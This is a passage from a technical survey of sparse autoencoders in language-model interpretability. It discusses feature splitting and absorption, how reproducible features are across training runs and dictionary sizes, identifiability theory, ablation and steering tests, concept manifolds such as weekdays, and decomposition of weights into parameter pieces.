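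*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) measured feature splitting and absorption in Gemma Scope SAEs, using the first letters of words as known concepts. The researchers trained $k$-sparse probes to recognise each letter and looked for jumps in accuracy as $k$ increased. Letting the probe use a second latent improved accuracy markedly for "L", which suggests that the feature had split in two, but made little difference for "N". Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs. After identifying the split latents, the researchers measured absorption and found that it was more common in wider or sparser SAEs.

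Different runs might absorb different words, but Paulo and Belrose doubt that this is the main reason the runs disagree. Absorption gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, whereas both changes made their runs agree more.

### Features that reappear and features that don't

The same average can arise because most features reappear in some runs or because some features reappear in most runs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were *stable*, which they define as reappearing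 in at least 95% of the other runs, and up to a tenth were *unstable*, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features did much more damage than removing unstable ones, even though the unstable set was active more often in total. They set randomly chosen features to zero and measured the loss of explained variance and the damage to GPT-2's predictions. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Four unstable features therefore have a combined rate of $4 \times 0.18\% = 0.72\%$, compared with 0.44% for one stable feature.

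According to their descriptions, unstable features often responded to pieces of words, such as "wr" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with fairly accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in the descriptions of 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones. Using only the descriptions, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy, though on a test set of only 100 examples.

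As a null control, Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, which is good evidence that stable features reflect something GPT-2 learned. Automated readability scores fail this control, because many features still had high detection scores.

The directions of the unstable features were concentrated in a part of the activation space that was similar from run to run, so these features were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same subspace but represent it with different axes, much as Network A and Network B do with the same plane.

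An experiment on artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features demonstrated this mechanism. The directions of 80 features could point anywhere, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. The 80 unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run and matched the true directions, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so many different sets of directions can produce the same sums.

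Real unstable features are far less confined. Their *effective rank*, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions occupies, is about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768, compared with about 620 for stable features. Two subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The experiments show that a shared subspace can cause instability but, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, not that it causes all instability. If a concept naturally fills several dimensions, there may be no single correct set of axes for it.

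### Making features reproducible

The type of SAE makes a large difference. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| SAE type | Average active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
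| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |

*HierarchicalTopK* trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. At similar sparsity, the dictionary types with more stable features reconstruct the activations less accurately. Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features. In the main TopK setting, their share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

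Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by combining runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Its readability score was higher than the TopK autoencoder's (0.850 compared with 0.818), its probing score was 0.017 higher, and its two scores for removing latents were 0.011 and 0.017 lower. Given the noise levels in Chanin's audit, only the readability difference is large enough to take seriously. The further training also made some of the features less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

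Other researchers have tried tying the dictionary's directions to examples from the data, training on text that the language model wrote itself, and ordering the latents so that the first few must give a rough reconstruction on their own. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if two runs with unlimited data are guaranteed to learn approximately the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. Checking this doesn't require knowing the true features, but a method that fails can't be reliably finding them.

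The codes need checking separately because two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still activate different latents. For example, suppose a dictionary contains perpendicular directions of length 1 for "blue" and "square", and a third for "blue square", equal to their sum divided by $\sqrt2$. One encoder can reconstruct a blue square perfectly by setting the first two latents to 1, and another can do so by setting only the third to $\sqrt2$. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an accurate alternative that activates different latents. Leask and colleagues and Gerasimov and colleagues match only decoder directions, so their comparisons can't detect this difference.

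Nelson and colleagues also prove that the codes are nearly identifiable if the dictionary meets a condition on the latents that the data activate. Take the latents active on any two inputs, and let $z$ be any code that uses only those latents. For some small $\delta$, the dictionary $D$ must satisfy

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

The example above fails if some inputs activate "blue" and "square" and others activate "blue square". The code $(1, 1, -\sqrt2)$ has length 2, but its reconstruction is zero.

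Nelson and colleagues' *identifiable SAE* (iSAE) addresses three weaknesses of ordinary TopK autoencoders: they store opposite concepts as separate latents, their directions may be too similar, and their encoders may be too simple to find the best sparse code. For instance, the iSAE allows negative values, so one latent can represent both a concept and its opposite. They report that it is more stable and has lower reconstruction error than standard TopK autoencoders.

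More training data also helps SAEs find the same features, even after the usual scores have stopped improving. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was very close to that of the full run with 25 million tokens, and probing scores were similar even with 5 million. But for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full run after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Two full runs with different seeds might not match completely either, so the highest achievable match may be below 100%. Still, the results show that we can't infer from good reconstruction and probing scores whether the features would reappear in another run.

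Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, as a training sample grows, SAEs trained on all of it and on a fixed fraction of it converge on the same features. One assumption is that the training objective has a single best set of features, because if several sets are equally good, more data won't make the SAEs converge.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that much of this variation is what we should expect from dictionaries that are too small, even if there is one true set of features. They start from a postulate about how a model represents an input $x$:

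$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i.$$

There are $M$ directions $a_i$. The feature values $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ features are active on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that sparse codes can be recovered. This means that for some $\gamma > 0$, every code $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries must satisfy $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$, where $A$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions.

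From this, Peng and colleagues derive a uniqueness theorem. Suppose the features occur in every combination of $K$, with strengths that vary enough. Consider another dictionary that meets the same conditions and reconstructs every input exactly. It must be the same dictionary, apart from the order of its features, if it has

- the same number of directions and the same limit on active features,
- a lower limit on active features, or
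- fewer directions and a limit below $2K$.

If $K = 32$, for example, a dictionary missing even one of the original directions must sometimes use at least 64 active features. The original features are atomic in the sense that no exact description uses fewer active features.

This is compatible with the blue-square example, in which the larger dictionary halves the number of active latents, because one "blue square" latent is enough only if blueness and squareness always occur in the same proportion. If their strengths vary independently, a single direction can't represent every mixture. Absorption depends on a similar restriction. If an input produced $d_S + 2d_{\text{short}}$, the absorbing dictionary would have to set "starts with S" to −1, which isn't allowed. Whether the theorem applies to a real model therefore depends partly on how freely its features vary.

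The *recovery principle* covers dictionaries that are too small for the full list. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features after the $m$ most common. If an SAE with $m$ latents has the right sparsity and comes close enough to the lowest possible error, it approximately recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

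where $C$ is a constant. It also requires that no feature always occurs together with another, though a further theorem covers simple hierarchies in which a specific feature implies a general one. Larger dictionaries should thus keep the common features and add rarer ones.

The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed features grows only with the square root of the dictionary size. Ignoring the constant factor, a dictionary of 4,096 has 64 guaranteed features. SAEs recovered many more in simulations, but the theorem doesn't predict how many they should recover in practice.

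Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparing texts by meaning. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, 73% of the directions in one model's 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, as did 69% for the other model. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the median was 1% and the maximum 15%, so the similarity of the texts alone doesn't explain the matches.

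The most surprising prediction was that general features lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. The table shows how often the best latent for "starts with a" responded to words with four different beginnings:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

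In the mid-sized dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had each absorbed part of the general direction. Peng and colleagues compare these mixed latents to molecules that split into atoms when the dictionary is large enough.

The largest dictionary also had 128 active latents per input, compared with 32 for the other two, so its size may not explain why the general feature returned. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

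### How far do the results conflict?

The headline percentages differ partly because they answer different questions. All of these comparisons use a cosine threshold of 0.7:

| Study | Activations | What differs between SAEs | Directions compared | Matching features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | Training run (ReLU) | Decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | Seed (TopK) | Decoder | about 75% |
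| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | Seed (TopK) | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | Size: 4,096 against all larger | Decoder | 69–73% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | Training data | Decoder | 26–59% |

The type of SAE probably explains most of the gap between the two GPT-2 results, since Gerasimov and colleagues' own ReLU autoencoders were also highly stable. Requiring one-to-one matches makes little difference, because they found almost the same matches without that requirement.

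The choice of model doesn't fully explain the lower figure for Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on a middle layer of that model's residual stream, and 57% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs. Paulo and Belrose studied a feedforward layer and required the encoders to match as well. Either difference could have lowered their result.

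Features can also persist in larger dictionaries even if different seeds disagree on many features. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or only 2% of the largest dictionary, so the common features can persist while many of the other 98% depend on the run. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that more frequently active features were more likely to reappear, as the recovery principle predicts, although some frequently active features did not.

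Allowing fewer active latents made runs agree more, but according to Peng and colleagues, it also causes SAEs to merge features. Every run could therefore be making the same mistakes at the setting with the highest agreement, so agreement alone is not enough to choose the number of active latents.

It also remains open whether the atomic theory holds for the layers of generative models. These layers have a separate activation vector for every token, which later layers use to predict the next token, and they may not have the same limits on how many features are active or how freely those features vary. In Gemma Scope, which covers such layers, wider SAEs had more absorption, not less. The theory may fail there, or those SAEs may still have been too small or allowed too few active latents. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next. A good test would vary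 dictionary size, sparsity and seed separately, and check whether lost general features return in every run.

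## Does the model itself compute with these features?

The stable features Gerasimov and colleagues found probably reflect something GPT-2 learned, because far fewer features are stable when GPT-2's weights are random. But this doesn't show that GPT-2 computes with them. An SAE learns only from one layer's activations, not from what later layers do with them. A feature could therefore appear in every SAE training run even though later layers use some other combination of the same activations.

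### What "a real unit" could mean

By the strictest standard, a feature is real if it is a variable that later layers use. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to their own method in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They aim to divide a network into the mechanisms it uses to compute its output, but they say one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

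Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory of atomic features relies instead on the same features recurring across dictionaries. If the activations have a unique sparse description, good dictionaries should converge on it, whatever the later layers do. Paulo and Belrose make a weaker claim, that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose the dictionary size that suits the task is consistent with that claim.

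The answer for a given feature can depend on which of these readings we use. Suppose later layers read sentiment $s$ and tense $t$ from the film reviews, but an analyst describes the activations with Network B's coordinates, $u$ and $v$. For "The film was wonderful", $u$ is 1.41 and $v$ is 0. Setting $u$ to zero removes both the sentiment and the tense, so the output changes a lot, even though no later layer reads $u$ by itself. A large causal effect therefore shows that the model depends on something along a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's own variables.

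### What interventions can show

Researchers mainly use three causal tests. They set a latent to zero (*ablation*), steer with it, or replace the whole activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The replacement test shows whether a dictionary as a whole preserves the information later layers use. It can't distinguish between dictionaries that reconstruct equally well, so the film-review dictionary with separate latents for praise and past tense would pass, as would the one with a single latent for past-tense praise.

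Imperfect reconstruction also complicates ablation. Suppose the activation is (3, 2, 1) and the model's score for some word is the sum of the three numbers. An SAE has a latent for each of the first two numbers but none for the third.

| What later layers receive | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 2, 1) | 6 |
| Reconstruction | (3, 2, 0) | 5 |
| Reconstruction without the first latent | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
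| Original minus the first latent's contribution | (0, 2, 1) | 3 |

The score falls by 4 from the first row to the third, but the latent accounts for only 3 of that. The other 1 comes from the part the SAE missed. By this comparison, even a latent with no effect on the score would seem to lower it by 1.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends keeping the missing part in place. If $h$ is the activation, $D$ the matrix of decoder directions, and $z$ and $z'$ the latents before and after the edit, the new activation is

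$$h' = h + D(z'-z).$$

This is the last row of the table. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* instead measures a feature's effect by comparing the second row with the third, both of which leave out the missing part. Both methods give 3 here, but they can give different results in a real network because its later layers are nonlinear.

Neither correction explains what the missing part does. Important computations might depend on it, so when some researchers map how features affect each other, they include the reconstruction error as a separate node to keep its contribution visible.

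A small effect is ambiguous as well, because other parts of the network can compensate for an ablated feature.

### Features that detect and features that control

Mueller and colleagues suspected that the features that best detect a concept may not be the ones that control it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) introduces separate measures for these two roles.

They start with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix to get a score for every token. The 20 highest-scoring tokens are the feature's list. The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the *output score*, the researchers turn the feature up strongly after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the highest-ranked token from the list. If it has rank $r$ and probability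 $p$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{V}\right)p,$$

and the output score is the increase in $P$ caused by steering. $V$ is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the increase in probability.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. At moderate strength, the feature had no clear effect on the text. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" and its variants on its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

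Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third had high output scores. Features in between scored low on both, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of that increase is built in, because the same list defines both the output score and success. A separate benchmark, AxBench, provides a better test. Wu and colleagues (2025) created it to compare steering methods and found that SAEs did poorly. These are scores for Gemma-2-9B:

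| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

*Difference in means* steers the model with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't. LoRA trains a small set of added weights, and prompting asks the model for the concept.

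The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is correct when measured against AxBench's SAE results. Compared with their own unfiltered results, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, so the rest of the gain must come from other differences in the set-up. Selecting features by their effect helps, but prompting still scored about twice as high.

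*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that the features whose activity best tracks a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction worked about as well, which suggests one concept's influence can be spread over several split features.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) ask which parts of the model a feature is connected to. They treat the encoder direction as the feature's input and the decoder direction as its output, and compare both with the model's weights, which requires no example texts.

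Comparing a feature's encoder direction with each token's input vector shows which tokens should activate it, and comparing its decoder direction with each token's output vector shows which tokens it should promote. A feature counts as *semantic* if its ten best-matching tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. The thresholds come from the median feature in one layer, so the resulting percentages are relative to that baseline.

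By this standard, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B promote a coherent set of tokens, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early features do, but more than half of those in the final layer do. Many of Llama's early features instead respond to a coherent set of input tokens. Gemma uses the same vectors for input and output tokens while Llama has separate ones, which probably explains why the two roles are easier to tell apart in Llama.

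Features can also affect *attention*, the process by which a token collects information from earlier tokens. Each attention head computes a *query* for the token that collects and a *key* for every token it could collect from. The score for feature $i$ as query and feature $j$ as key is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are what the head computes from the two decoder directions and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the head's dimension. A high score means that a token with feature $i$ tends to collect information from tokens with feature $j$. Such a feature may have a specific job without promoting any recognisable word.

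Liu and Deng tested these predictions by ablation. They paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one of similar size that was active at the same position. In 88–100% of the pairs in each layer tested, ablating the semantic feature had the larger effect on the *logit* of its best token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Features predicted to focus a head's attention on a few tokens also affected that head far more than their matched controls did.

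The first result is partly arithmetic, because subtracting a decoder direction that points towards a token's output vector lowers that token's logit unless later layers compensate. The ablations also used the prompt that activated each feature most strongly, so they don't show how much the feature matters in ordinary text. The attention results tell us more about the model's computation, since they show that the next layer uses these directions to determine which positions it takes information from. But the same head might also respond to many other directions that no SAE has learned.

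### Removing features for single words

The obvious way to test a feature that responds to one word is to check whether removing it changes that word's logit. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) selected features whose decoder directions were much closer to one token's input vector than to any other token's. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the change in that token's logit. As controls, they used other features from the same SAE with similar activation strength.

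The logit fell significantly more than for the controls in 178 of 208 layers, counting each layer once for every SAE family tested on it. In models that use the same vectors for input and output, some of the drop again follows from arithmetic, because the method selects directions close to token vectors. The researchers therefore repeated part of the test with controls that were equally close to token vectors, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

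"Causally necessary" is a strong term for effects of this size. Features for content nouns lowered the logit by an average of 0.063, which reduces the token's odds against any token whose logit is unchanged by about 6%. Features for numbers lowered it by an average of 0.522, which reduces those odds by about 41%. Only 13% of the noun features changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of the number features.

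Depth changed the kind of damage. Ablations in late layers had larger direct effects on the output, and those in early layers disrupted more of the layers that followed. The choice of SAE mattered too:

| Language model | SAE family | Layers with a significant effect | Features with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68% |
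| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 98% |

*Recovery* means that the token's logit-lens rank at the same layer after the ablation is at most about twice its rank before. High recovery suggests that other features carry the same information.

For the full-depth tests, Cho and colleagues ran Llama Scope SAEs only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and the other two families only on Gemma. The difference between Llama Scope and the other families could therefore come from the language model, although the abstract presents it as a comparison on the same base model. The two rows for Gemma-3-1B are better evidence that the SAE family matters, because the language model is the same. The effect is significant in about a third of the layers with one family and almost three quarters with the other. If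 ablation revealed only the model's own variables, we wouldn't expect the results to depend so much on who trained the SAE.

### When a feature's effect depends on the prompt

Even a feature that causally affects the output may not push it in the same direction every time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* separates *value-like* features, which are tied to fixed information such as a city's country, from *pointer-like* features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. One such operation is copying, where the prompt gives a random list of words and then repeats part of it, and the model has to continue the list.

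The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents. To find pointer-like features, the researchers selected latents that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples, across different words and prompt formats. This gave between 4 and 78 features for each of four tasks. In one task, the model had to find trigger words and output the label the prompt had assigned to them. Removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active control features left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one of them accuracy fell by only 4.3 percentage points.

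To measure consistency, the researchers ablated each feature in many prompts and recorded the changes in all the logits as a vector. If $v_a$ is the vector for prompt $a$, scaled to length 1, the consistency over $n$ prompts is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b} v_a\cdot v_b.$$

$C$ is 1 for a feature that always has the same effect. But suppose a feature helps the model copy words, and removing it lowers only the output for "apple" in one prompt and only the output for "car" in another. The feature does the same job both times, but $C$ is 0 because the two effects are perpendicular.

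Of the 239 pointer-like features, counted separately for each task and SAE, only three had a consistent direction. Three more had effects confined to a few dimensions. The other 233 were diffuse or didn't fit any of the patterns tested. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data, 25 (about 0.2%) had a consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of the value-like features had effects with some low-dimensional structure.

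These counts depend on the thresholds and come from a single layer of one model. They undermine the practice of steering with a fixed direction and expecting a fixed result, but they aren't evidence against pointer-like features being real, since a variable in an ordinary computer program can specify where the program looks and have a different effect on every run.

### Concepts that form a curve

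So far, every feature has been a single direction with a strength. Some concepts may need more than that. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, credit Engels and colleagues (2024) with showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An idealised version places day $k$, counting from Monday as 0, at

$$p_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

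Going forward one day is a rotation by about 51 degrees, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. No single direction can preserve this arrangement. For example, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The two coordinates represent the day together, just as the sine and cosine that the β-VAE learned together represent rotation.

An SAE's latents can't be negative, but it could cover the plane with four directions, one along each half of the two axes. The active latents would then add up to 1.27 on average. Alternatively, it could give each day its own direction, so that a single latent with a value of 1 reconstructs the day perfectly. The sparsity penalty favours the second solution. An ordinary encoder can learn it: if $\theta$ is the angle between the activation and a day's direction, the latent

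$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2.66\cos\theta - 1.66)$$

is 1 on that day and 0 on all the others.

The result is seven readable features, but none of them shows that the days form a circle. Steering with them can also produce the wrong day. If we add the Wednesday direction to a Monday activation, the sum points exactly towards Tuesday and is 25% longer than a Tuesday activation.

Colours vary continuously, so there is no natural number of pieces to divide them into. If an SAE covers a circle of hues with $m$ evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time, the largest squared error is $\sin^2(\pi/m)$, which is 0.19 for seven directions and 0.05 for 14. A larger dictionary can therefore keep reducing the error by splitting the circle more finely, without adding a new concept.

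Bhalla and colleagues study curved structures of this kind, which they call *manifolds*, though they admit the word is "partly hope". In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found smooth shapes for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation from the average for one value to the average for another changed the model's output gradually and predictably. This shows that the model's output depends on position along these shapes, although some smoothness is expected in any network because small changes to activations usually have small effects.

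They distinguish several ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold. In *shattering*, separate latents cover separate pieces, as in the weekday example. In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group is enough. They prove that capture is possible if reconstruction is accurate and the dictionary directions are different enough. For a two-dimensional concept, the absolute cosine similarity between any two directions must be below 1/3. The proof assumes an ideal encoder, which a trained SAE may not have.

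On artificial data with 48 known manifolds, a TopK autoencoder came closest to capturing the manifolds when about four latents were active. It shattered them with fewer active latents and diluted them with more. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. The SAEs needed many more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. In the case of calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, while others responded to the decade.

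To recover a manifold from its pieces, Bhalla and colleagues use a statistical model of which latents are active together. Let $s_i$ be +1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. They fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big),$$

where $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active and $J_{ij}$ for its direct link with another. A strongly negative link can be as informative as a positive one, because latents for different weekdays are almost never active on the same token. Similarity of direction would miss this, since the ideal directions for Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90. The method recovered known groups, such as colours and temperature, and suggested a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific text.

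Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain why dictionaries differ between runs, why steering is brittle and why automated descriptions fail. Manifolds plausibly explain part of this, since a circle can be divided into features in many equally good ways. But curved concepts can't be the whole explanation, because Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features were all single directions, and three of the four SAE types still recovered few of them.

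### Decomposing the weights

Another response is to look for units in the network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) argues that activations are the *result* of a network's mechanisms, so decomposing them doesn't immediately tell us how to decompose the mechanisms themselves. Its method stored every component as a full copy of the network's weights, which took a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced the cost by dividing each weight matrix $W$ into simpler pieces:

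$$W \approx \sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}.$$

Piece $c$ reads the input along $V_c$ and writes the result along $U_c$. As with an SAE, there can be more pieces than dimensions.

There are many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so the method needs further conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and as few as possible should matter for any given input. Removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter must also leave the output unchanged.

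For example, suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second, and only one input is non-zero at a time. One piece for each input works well, because the piece for the zero input contributes nothing and can be removed. If the pieces instead read the sum and the difference of the inputs, both are needed whichever input is non-zero, so these conditions rule them out.

Decomposing the model's weights into pieces should also prevent feature splitting. In an SAE, two latents can divide a concept between them, with each fully active in its own contexts. If two pieces of the weights read and write along the same directions, they can't be active separately in this way. The pieces must add up to the original weights, so each supplies only part of the output every time and neither can be removed.

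Bushnaq and colleagues made the removal test stricter. Earlier versions removed random combinations of the unneeded pieces, but theirs searches for the combination that does the most damage. They tested the method on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and compared it with *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. The pieces were about as readable as transcoder latents, split less, and gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

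This is closer to testing what the model computes, since the pieces are parts of the weights it computes with. But the model is tiny, and the result still depends on a learned method because a second network has to learn which pieces matter for which input. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the work by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of texts, but leaves the rest of the model unexplained.

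### Does it matter if the features are useful?

Some of the strongest criticism of SAEs is about whether they outperform simpler tools, rather than whether they find real units. On AxBench, ordinary SAE steering did worse than a difference in means. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* reports a similar result for controlling the language in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers. The difference in means scored 84.5 when computed from ordinary activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. The paper cautions that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole gap.

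Probing results have also been disappointing. Some studies found that classifiers trained on SAE latents did better than classifiers trained on activations. According to the same survey, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) showed that much of this advantage disappeared once the activation-based classifiers could also combine information from all the tokens in a text. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and it gave SAE research a lower priority.

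*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse at tasks such as probing and steering, but argues that these tasks don't test SAEs' main strength. In these tasks, someone already knows the concept and can label examples of it. An SAE can also suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, such as an unexpected property of medical notes that predicts a patient's health, or one that biases a model's decisions.

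This reply is reasonable, because a labelled probe can't find a concept without a label. It also changes what researchers have to show. If a feature leads them to suspect that some property of medical notes predicts health, they can test that on new patients, whether or not any language model uses the feature. If they claim that the property biases an existing model, they also need evidence that this model depends on it.

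A feature can therefore be useful even if the model does not compute with it. A classifier may rely on information that the language model carries but never uses, and steering may work by pushing the model into a state it would never reach on its own. Conversely, a model may constantly use a pointer-like feature even though no fixed push along its direction gives a predictable result. Usefulness also depends on the task. For example, removing information about language from text representations can improve search across languages, while strengthening it helps control which language a model answers in.
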